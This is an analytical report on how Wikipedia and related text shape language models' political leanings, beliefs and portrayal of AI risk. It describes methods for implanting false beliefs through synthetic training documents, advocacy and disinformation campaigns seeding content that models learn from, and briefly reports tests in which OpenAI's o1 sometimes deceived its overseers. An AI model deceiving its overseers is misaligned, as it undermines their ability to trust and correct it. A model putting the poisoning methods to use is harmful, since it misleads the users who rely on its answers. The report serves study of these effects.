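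That result has at least two possible explanations. True statements may agree with left-leaning positions more often on some subjects, such as climate change, or the collections of "truthful" statements may themselves be slanted. Either way, a left-leaning answer from a finished model is not good evidence that the model got its lean from Wikipedia.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies measured different kinds of bias, and they did so in different ways.

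| Study | Kind of bias | Measure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceron and colleagues | Positions on policy | Agreement with statements in many wordings | In the base model, and usually stronger after post-training |
| Waight and colleagues | Favorability toward governments | Comparison of written answers | After additional pretraining |
| Bladon and Bent | Preference between two countries | Probability of each permitted answer | Mainly after post-training |

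A model could easily support a larger welfare state before post-training and come to prefer one country over another afterward. Bladon and Bent also left out the subjects state media insists on most, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, while Waight and colleagues asked directly about China's leaders and political system.

Bladon and Bent found that all seven base models became more favorable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 in log-odds. This fits the case for pretraining, since Waight and colleagues' account predicts a shift in this direction. However, the scenarios may have contributed to the shift, because the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency.

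The example answers used to post-train Olmo 3 contained fewer political documents than its pretraining corpus, but those documents were much more lopsided. After training on them, the model took the same side as before on most issues, but more strongly. Pretraining may therefore supply associations that post-training strengthens, suppresses or redirects.

Some biases barely change during the later stages of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small OLMo 2 model on pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. After training on example answers, the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 59.1% of pairs, and the share stayed between 59% and 60% through the rest of post-training. A finding about one kind of bias is therefore weak evidence about where biases in general come from.

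### How could researchers isolate Wikipedia's effect?

The most direct experiment would be to train two groups of models from scratch on the same corpus, but with Wikipedia removed for one group. Researchers would also need to remove copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites, and replace everything they removed with an equal amount of text on the same subjects, so that the group without Wikipedia was not trained on less information. After identical post-training, they would ask both groups the same political questions, varying the wording but keeping the description of the asker the same.

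The comparison would need several models in each group, because two models trained on the same text can still differ by chance. If stances vary between such models with a standard deviation of *s*, and each group has *n* models, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is:

standard error = *s* √(2 / *n*)

Suppose *s* is 0.04 on Ceron and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1. With four models in each group, the standard error is about 0.028, so the experiment would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.06. Detecting an effect a quarter of that size would take 16 times as many models. Wikipedia made up less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's corpus, and with a share that small, its effect on most political answers may be too small to detect without many more models.

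Researchers could instead keep Wikipedia in the corpus but rewrite some of its articles with a known slant. This would produce a larger and cleaner difference between the groups. It would show how sensitive a model is to changes in Wikipedia, but not how much of the model's current slant comes from Wikipedia. *Small edits, large models* (2026), discussed in the next section, examines the influence of real edits to articles about animal welfare.

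The closest study on politics is by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They took 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, then fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of a finished model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions.

The researchers tested how readily each copy accepted a user's arguments in a five-turn debate. Another language model played the user and argued from left-wing or right-wing values. In some debates, both kinds of user defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it extends state power. Even when the positions were the same, the models tested before any fine-tuning were more receptive to left-wing users.

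| Model | Left-wing users' advantage after Wikipedia | Left-wing users' advantage after Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

Training on Grokipedia's text almost entirely removed the advantage. Because both copies started from the same model and trained on the same subjects, the difference must come from how the two encyclopedias treat those subjects. This is the best evidence so far that an encyclopedia's slant can change how a model handles political arguments.

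The smaller model already favored left-wing users before its extra training, and the Wikipedia articles left that pattern in place. The experiment does not show that Wikipedia caused the original lean, which could have come from news, post-training or Wikipedia text in the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning also concentrates encyclopedia text at the very end of training, whereas pretraining mixes it with trillions of other tokens.

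The two sets of articles also differ in ways other than politics, so the second copy may have picked up some of Grok's writing style along with Grokipedia's slant. Training a third copy on Wikipedia articles in which researchers had changed only the political emphasis would help separate the effects of style and slant.

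## How far can edits to Wikipedia change what a model says?

Elbouanani and colleagues trained a model on more than 52,000 encyclopedia articles, which changed how it responded to political arguments. Campaigns to edit Wikipedia are usually much smaller. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that adds sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets and politicians, has recorded 125 edits on 115 pages.

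In *Small edits, large models*, Jasmine Brazilek, Maria Navas and Alexa Gnauck tested whether those edits influence language models. They disclose that Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits and that Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an animal-welfare research organization. They also recommend Wikipedia editing to other advocates as a cheap way to influence AI, so they had a reason to hope for a large effect.

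### Tracing the animal-welfare edits

The researchers extracted the text of the edits and removed empty entries, leaving 118 sections from 108 pages. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has. If the edits influence a model only on their own subject, they should affect its answers to the first set but not the second.

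The first test used TrackStar, which scores a document highly for a question if training on the document and training on the question would push a model's parameters in similar directions. The researchers paired 36 animal-welfare sections with other sections of the same articles, such as a company's history, and scored all 72 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The second test used MAGIC, which works backward through a training run to estimate how much worse a model would predict a question if one document had been left out. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and repeated the training five times with the documents in different orders.

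| | Animal-welfare questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Edited sections among TrackStar's top five | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Edited sections among MAGIC's top ten | 10 in every run | 4 to 6, depending on the run |

Chance would give about half in each case. The edits clearly matter more for animal-welfare questions, but that is expected, because a section on cage-free eggs should help a model predict a question about them more than a section on store locations would. The MAGIC comparison is an even easier test, because its random passages had nothing to do with the companies.

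The edits that most consistently ranked highest contained specific commitments, names and dates. One described the plan by Olive Garden's parent company to phase out eggs from battery cages, and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow. That edit reached the top ten in four of the five runs. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

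### Did the model learn a position or a vocabulary?

In the third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the random passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| After training on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
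| After training on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The study's abstract calls the animal-welfare text "held-out," meaning the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes testing each copy on the same two sets of text used for training. If that is what happened, part of the improvement comes from the model memorizing the passages.

A larger problem is that, as the researchers acknowledge, none of the three tests measured what a model says in conversation. A model can get better at predicting sentences about battery cages without its answers becoming more critical of the cages.

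Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, ran into this problem themselves. Some kinds of writing seemed to change a model's perplexity on animal-welfare questions, but the differences nearly disappeared once they gave the compared passages similar vocabulary. They therefore wrote 50 prompts, each with two possible endings that used almost the same animal-welfare terms but reached different conclusions. For each prompt they calculated:

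preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare ending − the same average for the other ending

Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.77 before any extra training and preferred the pro-welfare ending for 48 of the 50 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned copies on sets of 100 short passages. The score rose to 0.89 after training on passages with moral terms such as "cruelty" and fell to about 0.72 after training on matching passages in neutral, procedural language. Mistral 7B, a larger model, started at 0.59 and rose to 0.75 with the moral passages and about 0.68 with the neutral ones. In both models, hedged wording left a weaker preference than assertive wording.

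Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to assert a position instead of describing a scene. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires nearly the opposite, since editors must attribute opinions and avoid judgmental language. The passages in this experiment did not come from Wikipedia, but the results suggest that an edit following the rules would be better at teaching a model facts about a company's egg supply than at changing the model's moral outlook.

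### What did readers object to?

Several readers of the researchers' forum post summarizing the study, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, questioned whether it had isolated Wikipedia's effect. One proposed comparing true claims that appear on Wikipedia with equally plausible ones that do not, matched by how often they appear elsewhere. Another suggested finding a model whose training data included only about half of the edits, then testing it on all of them. Either design would better isolate Wikipedia's effect, although copies of its articles on other sites would complicate both.

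Other readers objected to the campaign itself. One said that Wikipedia should describe subjects neutrally and not serve as a propaganda tool, and another expected its regular editors to react badly to any deliberate agenda. Readers also argued over Wikipedia's ban on "meatpuppetry," or recruiting people to influence editors' decisions. A defender replied that the ban covers bringing allies into a dispute, and that inviting people to improve articles on a subject is allowed.

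The group's supporters pointed out that its edits cite reliable sources, and argued that an article is more balanced if it mentions documented abuses. That may be true of a single article, but a group that adds only one kind of fact can change the emphasis of a set of articles even if every sentence is accurate. An editor who checks one citation at a time is unlikely to notice.

### How much does pretraining dilute the edits?

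In these experiments, the edits made up half or all of the documents in the extra training. They would make up far less of a pretraining run. The study does not give the sections' length, so suppose they average 250 tokens, which gives about 30,000 tokens in total. Then:

share of training = tokens in the edits × passes ÷ training tokens

In a run like Olmo 3's, with about 0.67 passes over Wikipedia and 5.93 trillion training tokens, the edits would make up about 3 in every billion tokens (0.67 × 30,000 ÷ 5.93 trillion). With six passes in a run as long as Beam's, 23.8 trillion tokens, they would make up about 8 in every billion. The edits were therefore roughly 60 million to 300 million times more concentrated in the fine-tuning experiments than they would be in these runs.

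The researchers arrive at a much smaller figure. They assume that a leading model trains on 15 trillion tokens and their small model on 1 trillion, that developers give Wikipedia triple weight, and that the model makes three passes over the data:

15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

On this basis, they argue that moving to a leading model dilutes the edits only 1.7-fold, or two- to fivefold once they allow for other factors. But this calculation compares one pretraining run with another, whereas they measured their effects after fine-tuning on at most 236 documents, so the 1.7 does not apply to those results.

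The other assumptions are generous too. Triple weight and three passes mean the model trains on each article nine times, compared with 3.4 times for GPT-3 and 2.45 for LLaMA. The researchers also say that every known pretraining mix gives Wikipedia extra weight, but Olmo 3's does not.

Another reason fine-tuning may overstate the edits' effect is that it comes last, so no later training can weaken what the model has just learned. In pretraining, billions or trillions of other tokens may follow an article, and post-training comes after that.

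### Why might a tiny share still matter?

A source's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its effect on a model's answer about a narrow subject, because most of the corpus has nothing to do with that subject. The effect of a paragraph about one restaurant chain's eggs depends much more on how many other documents discuss those eggs than on how much code or how many cooking blogs the corpus contains.

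An edited section's share of the training text on its subject depends on how often the section is repeated and how much other text covers the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer repeats Wikipedia six times in training and that four copies of the section on other websites survive the removal of duplicates. The section then appears ten times. If the subject is obscure and the corpus contains 20 other documents on it, each used once, the section accounts for 10 of 30 appearances, or 33%. For a famous subject with 20,000 other documents, it accounts for 0.05%. Without the copies, and with only two-thirds of a pass over Wikipedia, the share for the obscure subject drops to about 3%.

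Edits to Wikipedia have the most potential to change what a model says about subjects that few people write about. This fits Kandpal, Deng and colleagues' finding that models did worst on trivia questions about facts that few documents mentioned. Seeing such a fact a few more times in training could help a model learn it, but would not guarantee that it does.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimated how repetition affects the amount of information a model stores, using models trained on invented biographies. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. The repetitions can be different wordings of the same fact, so one pass over a large corpus may present a well-known fact many times.

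The animal-welfare researchers add that news reports, trade publications and campaign groups reinforce the edits by repeating the same claims. That repetition would make a model more likely to learn the claims, but it also makes Wikipedia less necessary. If a model's training data already includes 50 news stories about a company's broken promise, a Wikipedia paragraph about it adds little.

### How much text does it take to implant a false belief?

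Research on synthetic documents gives a better idea of how much text it can take to change what a model says. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues invented 24 false claims and had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that presented each claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually implanting one claim at a time.

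One implanted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model had absorbed a claim or was only repeating it, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, except those that contradicted basic knowledge.

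The beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. A 250-token Wikipedia section used six times in training supplies 1,500 tokens, or 0.15% of the lower figure. Waight and colleagues likewise used thousands of scripted articles to shift a model's answers about China.

The comparison is rough because most of the invented claims contradicted something the model had already learned. A model should need less text to learn a true, uncontested detail about a supermarket. Even so, judging by these figures, one ordinary edit is unlikely to change what a model says about a widely documented fact.

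Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents implanted beliefs about as well as using many different ones. However, when Slocum and colleagues made the documents less varied without changing their number, models still answered direct questions as trained but were worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Word-for-word copies of a Wikipedia article might therefore help a model repeat a claim, but help it reason from that claim less than varied coverage would.

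### Do models learn to trust some sources more than others?

An edit could have more influence than its length suggests if models learned to trust Wikipedia's text more than other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training could teach a model to favor some sources in this way.

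In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and gave a model statements about who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which acted as source labels. Statements with the first label matched the answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first label identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did would be "Queen."

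The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each label, without any questions or answers, so the label was the only clue to a statement's reliability. In tests, the model made more use of the statements with the first label, because it had learned from earlier text which source to learn from. The effect was small but greater in larger models.

When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with statements that had a completely new label than with those that had the reliable label. This result does not fit a simple account of trust, and the researchers could not explain it.

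Allen-Zhu and Li found that labeling had a much larger effect. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, the amount of useful information a model stored fell by a factor of 20. When they added the same special token to the start of every useful biography, it fell only by a factor of 2. They did not tell the model that the token marked useful text. They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia paragraph. But their data was artificial and divided sharply into useful text and junk, unlike text on the web.

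In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried a similar idea on real web pages. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

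This result may not mean that models learn which websites to believe. Replacing every domain name with a random code worked equally well, so the model did not need to recognize the name "Wikipedia." Gao and colleagues think it could have learned from the pages themselves that one code marked useful text, or could have used the codes only to sort pages into groups. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a follow-up with artificial languages, found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts but caught up on longer ones.

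Standard pretraining leaves out web addresses, so a model would usually have to recognize Wikipedia from its style. Slocum and colleagues tested whether signs of authority inside a document matter by rewriting their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model adopted the false claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but consistency and direct repetition mattered more than apparent credibility.

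### Which sources do models favor when they look things up?

Models may treat sources differently when they read them in a prompt, as a chatbot does after a web search. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models far more than its style did. Including references, which Wikipedia's editors care about most, had a neutral or even negative effect.

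Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about a fictional person, place or organization. The tables in each pair differed only in one detail and the named source, so style could not affect the result. The models generally preferred information from government agencies, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last.

The two results are compatible because a list of references differs from the name of a trusted publisher. But Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference. A fine-tuning method reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the original preferences. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related weakness, in which a language model failed to lower its confidence properly when the evidence was unreliable.

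Together, the experiments suggest that models can learn to favor a source, but repetition often influences them more. They do not show that a sentence has more influence in pretraining because it comes from Wikipedia.

### The Pravda network's links in Wikipedia

If repetition can outweigh credibility, anyone who can publish in bulk has a way to influence models. The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media and Telegram, often in machine translation. It has published more than 3.7 million articles, according to *The Pravda network*, an overview by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the operation in 2024, and the European Union later sanctioned the company behind it. The network was still active in March 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned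 Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922, Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, and English Wikipedia 133.

The report treats the timing and subjects of the links as signs of a deliberate strategy, but does not establish who added them or why. Most of the links led to older parts of the network, especially a Crimean news site, and many were in biographies or articles on regional politics. Some of the Ukrainian articles used them to document Russian military losses. An editor looking for local news could easily have cited such a site without knowing who ran it, and volunteers who translate articles could have copied the links into other languages.

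The links are also weak evidence that the network influenced models through Wikipedia. Most training corpora exclude footnotes, so a link affects training mainly if an editor also added a claim from the site to the article's text. DFRLab found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity would direct users to the network's content without a warning, but chatbots with web search can find those sites without using Wikipedia.

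Estimates of the Pravda network's wider influence on chatbots vary. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, notes in *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* that some studies found that leading models repeated the network's narratives up to 33% of the time. ISD's own study found that popular models rarely cited the network's links. These findings can both be true because a model can repeat a narrative without citing the network, and the results depend on which questions researchers ask.

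### How well do sourcing rules keep planted material out?

The network's 3.7 million articles produced fewer than 2,000 links on Wikipedia, or about one for every 1,900 articles. This only roughly indicates how well the rules work, because nobody knows how many links people tried to add. But Wikipedia has a defense that the open web lacks, because editors can reject a claim published on 100 websites if they consider all 100 unreliable. A model that reads those sites may treat each copy as further support.

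DFRLab does not report how editors responded to its findings. Wikipedia's rules let editors remove the links, replace them with better sources, or delete claims that no reliable source supports. On English Wikipedia, they can also deprecate or blacklist a site. These measures work best when editors know that apparently separate websites belong to one operation. Many of the links were still there in 2025, even though VIGINUM had already exposed the network.

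The defense also depends on the language, because a small edition may have few people to check its sources. The researchers found only 28 links in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, both minority languages in Russia, but a model is likely to have much less other text in those languages to learn from.

Sourcing rules do little to stop a campaign like the Pro-Animal Wikipedians', because its edits cite acceptable sources. Editors can object that a section gives one aspect of a company too much space, but due weight is a matter of judgment and is harder to enforce than a ban on a website. The same would apply to advocates on any other subject, including AI safety.

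Training corpora use snapshots of Wikipedia, so planted material may remain in them even after editors remove it from the live article. If a snapshot includes a bad edit, later models can learn from it for as long as developers reuse that snapshot.

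## How do the rules shape what models learn about AI risk?

Some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction or another permanent catastrophe, which they call an existential risk. Others consider this far-fetched, or think worrying about it distracts from harms that AI already causes. People on every side have published in newspapers and journals, but many of the technical arguments and experiments first appeared in forum posts, in preprints or on AI companies' websites. Wikipedia's rules restrict the use of all three because they are self-published or primary sources.

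AI risk is also an unusual subject because language models learn about it from text about systems like themselves. How that text portrays AI could affect a model's behavior as well as its answers about the risk.

### Why is AI risk hard to source?

The online forum LessWrong has hosted much of the discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Specialists may criticize a post there in detail, but no independent publisher checks it. Wikipedia editors therefore generally can't cite the post, though they can cite a magazine article that gets the same argument slightly wrong.

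Suppose a researcher posts an argument on a forum, a newspaper columnist criticizes it, and the researcher replies there. An editor can cite the column for the criticism, but may have no acceptable source for the reply unless the researcher qualifies as a published expert. The same rule can work against people who doubt AI risk if their best arguments are on a blog.

Relying on the press also affects how Wikipedia describes experiments. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes deceived its overseers. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI describes the tests in some detail but cites only a story in *Time*. The description is reasonably careful and includes the low rates of deception (0.3% to 10%) and a warning that some scenarios were contrived. But an editor who works from a news story can include only what the journalist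 chose to report.

Sometimes a finding changes between the original study and Wikipedia. According to the same article, most of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, by 2040. The article cites a Live Science story about a broader analysis of predictions. The researchers who ran the survey instead reported an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A model trained on the article could learn the wrong date from a sentence that appears well sourced.

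### What does the article on existential risk cite?

In the fall of 2026, the article had 211 references. They fall into these groups:

| Type of source | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets and magazines | 120 | 57% |
| Websites of companies, research groups, advocates and individuals | 35 | 17% |
| Academic journals and conference papers | 28 | 13% |
| Books and book chapters | 16 | 8% |
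| Preprints | 7 | 3% |
| Official documents and archived lectures | 5 | 2% |

Some references could fit in more than one group. For example, the first row includes opinion essays that AI researchers wrote for magazines. The table also counts each reference once, however often editors cite it. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) 15 times, more than any other source.

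More than half of the article's references are to news outlets and magazines, although Wikipedia's rules generally rank journals and academic books above them. The article relies on news partly because it covers public statements, company announcements and government policy, which journalists report first.

The rules do not keep out all self-published work. Preprints and the websites in the second row make up 20% of the references. These include posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and a blog post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose published research would qualify him for the exception for established experts.

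None of the 211 references is a LessWrong post. Editors cite Yudkowsky's arguments from a conference paper, a book chapter and an essay in *Time* instead. An argument that began on a forum can enter Wikipedia once its author publishes it elsewhere, but arguments by people who write only on forums are more likely to be missing.

### How did news coverage change the article in 2026?

Under the due weight rule, a view can gain space without new evidence that it is correct. At least 31 of the article's references date from 2026, including 19 from September. Of the 31, 26 are to news outlets or magazines.

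Much of the September coverage followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI. Coxon warned that superhuman systems would arrive soon and criticized both companies' approach to building them. In response, Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, but added that existing models posed little risk.

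BBC News reported that estimate by Hubinger, which gave editors an independent source for a prominent specialist's view. If the estimate had appeared only in a forum comment, they would have had a weak case for including it. Editors now describe the exchange at length in the article's history section.

The coverage also gave editors more material from people who reject the warnings. The BBC reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no chance of the world ending in 2030. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that AI was very far from going rogue. The Wikipedia article now includes both men among the skeptics.

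A second example is Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors as it prepares to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Editors cite a report on the prospectus by Reuters, which is independent of Anthropic.

The prospectus makes the view more prominent, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Companies have an incentive to mention remote dangers to investors, because they may be sued over the ones they leave out and because a warning can make a product sound powerful.

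### How do Wikipedia's articles word the risk?

The opening of the article on existential risk presents the danger as something people have "hypothesized." Editors then give reasons why controlling a superintelligent machine might be hard, followed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun's objection that such a machine would not want to preserve itself unless someone programmed it to. The rest of the opening mostly covers experiments, warnings and calls for regulation.

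The body of the article follows a similar order. Editors explain how AI might become dangerous before they describe general opinion, and list people who endorse the concern before those who reject it. The skeptics include researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who argue that talk of extinction distracts from data theft, worker exploitation and bias.

More of the article explains the danger than disputes it. This can be consistent with due weight, because an article about an idea has to explain the idea, and editors also put objections beside particular arguments. For example, they follow Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal with the writer Michael Chorost's reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know that destroying humanity was wrong.

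Most of the contested claims are attributed to the people who hold them, as the neutrality policy requires. The article on AI safety is less careful in one sentence of its opening, which says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks "posed by advanced AI models." This wording presents the risk as real, which a reader could dispute, while the other article's opening presents it as a hypothesis.

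If many documents refer to "the existential risks posed by AI," a model may use the phrase even when a user asks whether those risks exist. Documents that refer to "AI doomers" could teach it to assume that they don't.

The article on existential risk also contains text from several periods. It identifies LeCun as Facebook's director of AI research in one passage and as Meta's chief AI scientist in another. It describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in the present tense, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The article also calls a 2026 paper a "meta-analysis," a study that combines numerical results, although the paper's title calls it a narrative review.

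These errors do not consistently favor one side. They suggest that editors add news to the article faster than they revise existing text, so a model trained on it may learn descriptions of AI from different years as if they were all current.

### AI safety researchers as editors

AI safety researchers wrote much of Wikipedia's article on AI alignment, their own field. Richard Ngo, Mantas Mazeika, Gavin Leech, Thomas Woodside and Sidney Hough contributed, along with other Wikipedia editors and a professional copy editor. They wanted an introduction that newcomers could follow and that AI researchers would accept as accurate. When they announced the article on LessWrong, it had about 20,000 unique readers a month.

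The group told other editors about the project on the article's talk page and shared public drafts, so others could object. Expert knowledge is useful on a technical subject, but experts who choose to work on a problem are likely to think it important, so they may give less space than an outsider would to the view that it is not.

Ngo, Mazeika and Woodside also helped write preprints that the article on existential risk cites. It cites one of these, an overview of catastrophic AI risks that Mazeika and Woodside wrote with Dan Hendrycks, six times. The overlap shows how small the field is, since the same people can write the research, help write an encyclopedia article about it, and be cited in another. It doesn't show that any of them added the citations.

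Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from writing about themselves, their employers or their clients. The guideline is harder to apply to a whole field. A researcher who writes about AI alignment is contributing expertise, like a biologist who writes about cells, but may also be promoting a cause that needs funding and recruits.

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and often work on AI risk, have discussed this problem among themselves. A guide they wrote for new editors recommends choosing articles partly by how many people read them and how influential those readers are. It also warns that using Wikipedia for promotion would break the site's rules and probably backfire. Like the animal-welfare volunteers, these editors could still shift Wikipedia's emphasis if they all choose subjects the movement considers important.

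The argument became more heated over mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs. In 2025 two people from the AI safety community wrote Wikipedia's first article on it, then published a forum post that encouraged others to fill similar gaps. They described editing Wikipedia as a low-effort way to help the field grow and gain credibility with outsiders.

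By August 2025, Wikipedia editors were citing the post on the article's talk page as evidence of bad sourcing and conflicts of interest. Some removed citations to preprints. A researcher who had written much of the article's technical content objected that specialists widely used and cited those papers, and said he would rather write something of his own than continue the dispute.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The post gave editors good reason to check whether the article was promotional, and citations within a small field do not replace independent review. But much interpretability work appears in preprints and on company websites. If editors exclude these sources, they may have to rely on a journalist's simpler account and may lose contributors who could correct it.

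### The dispute over LessWrong

Critics of AI safety groups can also influence how Wikipedia covers those groups. The best-known allegation of such influence concerns David Gerard, a volunteer who became a Wikipedia administrator in 2004 and has made more than 200,000 edits. He is also a prominent critic of LessWrong and effective altruism, and helps run RationalWiki, which has mocked both.

*Reliable Sources*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia's sourcing rules to damage LessWrong's reputation. The writer has friends in the communities Gerard criticizes and says he is not "a disinterested observer." The essay links to many of the edits it describes, so readers can check what Gerard changed more easily than they can check the claims about his motives.

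Much of the essay concerns two subjects in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. One is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on the forum in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The other is neoreaction, an online movement that rejects liberal democracy in favor of hierarchy and unitary rule.

Gerard began editing the LessWrong article in 2014, soon after *Slate* published a story about the basilisk, and became its most frequent editor. TracingWoodgrains argues that he gave the basilisk and neoreaction too much prominence and removed favorable material. Neoreactionaries sometimes posted on LessWrong, as the technology site TechCrunch had reported in a single sentence. But fewer than 2% of the forum's users identified as neoreactionaries in a survey. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular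 blogger in the same community, had both publicly opposed the movement.

The essay's most serious claim about sourcing concerns a chain of publications:

1. Gerard worked extensively on RationalWiki's articles about the basilisk and neoreaction.
2. His friend Elizabeth Sandifer wrote a self-published book that discussed both subjects and cited the basilisk article. Gerard said he had spent six months researching, editing and helping to publicize it.
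3. Another writer, whom the essay describes as a friend of a friend, published an essay about the book.
4. Gerard cited that essay on Wikipedia as a source for the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction.

If this account is right, the citation made an idea that Gerard had helped develop look independently supported. Wikipedia's rules against original research and circular sourcing are meant to prevent this, but an editor who checked only the citation would see a published essay by someone else.

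Other parts of the essay are less certain. A German newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, also connected LessWrong with neoreaction, and TracingWoodgrains suspects the paper took the claim from an article Gerard had edited. The newspaper said it could no longer reconstruct how the writer had researched the story, so the source of the claim remains a guess.

### What is the case for Gerard's decisions?

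Gerard declined to comment for the essay, saying he did not consider it a productive use of his time. His edits and discussions show his reasoning, but a critic chose the ones the essay presents.

Gerard generally holds that editors should use what reliable sources report, and that if no such source has covered something, "the real world didn't care." This is a blunt version of due weight. LessWrong's users know more than a journalist about what they usually discuss, but Wikipedia doesn't let communities decide how articles describe them. If it did, companies and political parties could demand the same.

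Several of the disputed edits are easy to defend on this basis. Gerard removed a block of favorable text, explaining that an article "should not read like publicity material." He also deleted the news that a new team had redesigned the forum in 2018, because no reliable source had reported it. Many experienced editors would have done the same to an article about a small company.

It is harder to say whether the survey belonged in the article. Gerard added it himself, then questioned its reliability and later removed it. Since LessWrong was surveying its own users, an editor could reasonably exclude the survey as self-published or keep it under the exception for uncontroversial facts about the publisher. But a figure that rebuts a damaging claim may be too self-serving to qualify for that exception.

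Gerard also rejected the idea that his hostility to LessWrong made him as partial as its supporters. In a similar dispute about effective altruism, he argued that advocating a fringe movement is "not symmetrical" with declining to advocate it. The argument has some force, because an editor who dislikes astrology is not as partial as an astrologer. It is less convincing when the editor has spent years campaigning against the group elsewhere, and it assumes the group is fringe, which was part of the dispute.

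Gerard was not the only person who saw a connection with neoreaction. A reader who otherwise appreciated the essay thought it understated the link, and noted that Curtis Yarvin, neoreaction's founder, had appeared around a recent event that attracted many people from the community. The section survived a challenge from other editors in 2019, which may mean that they found Gerard's sources adequate, or only that his opponents gave up first.

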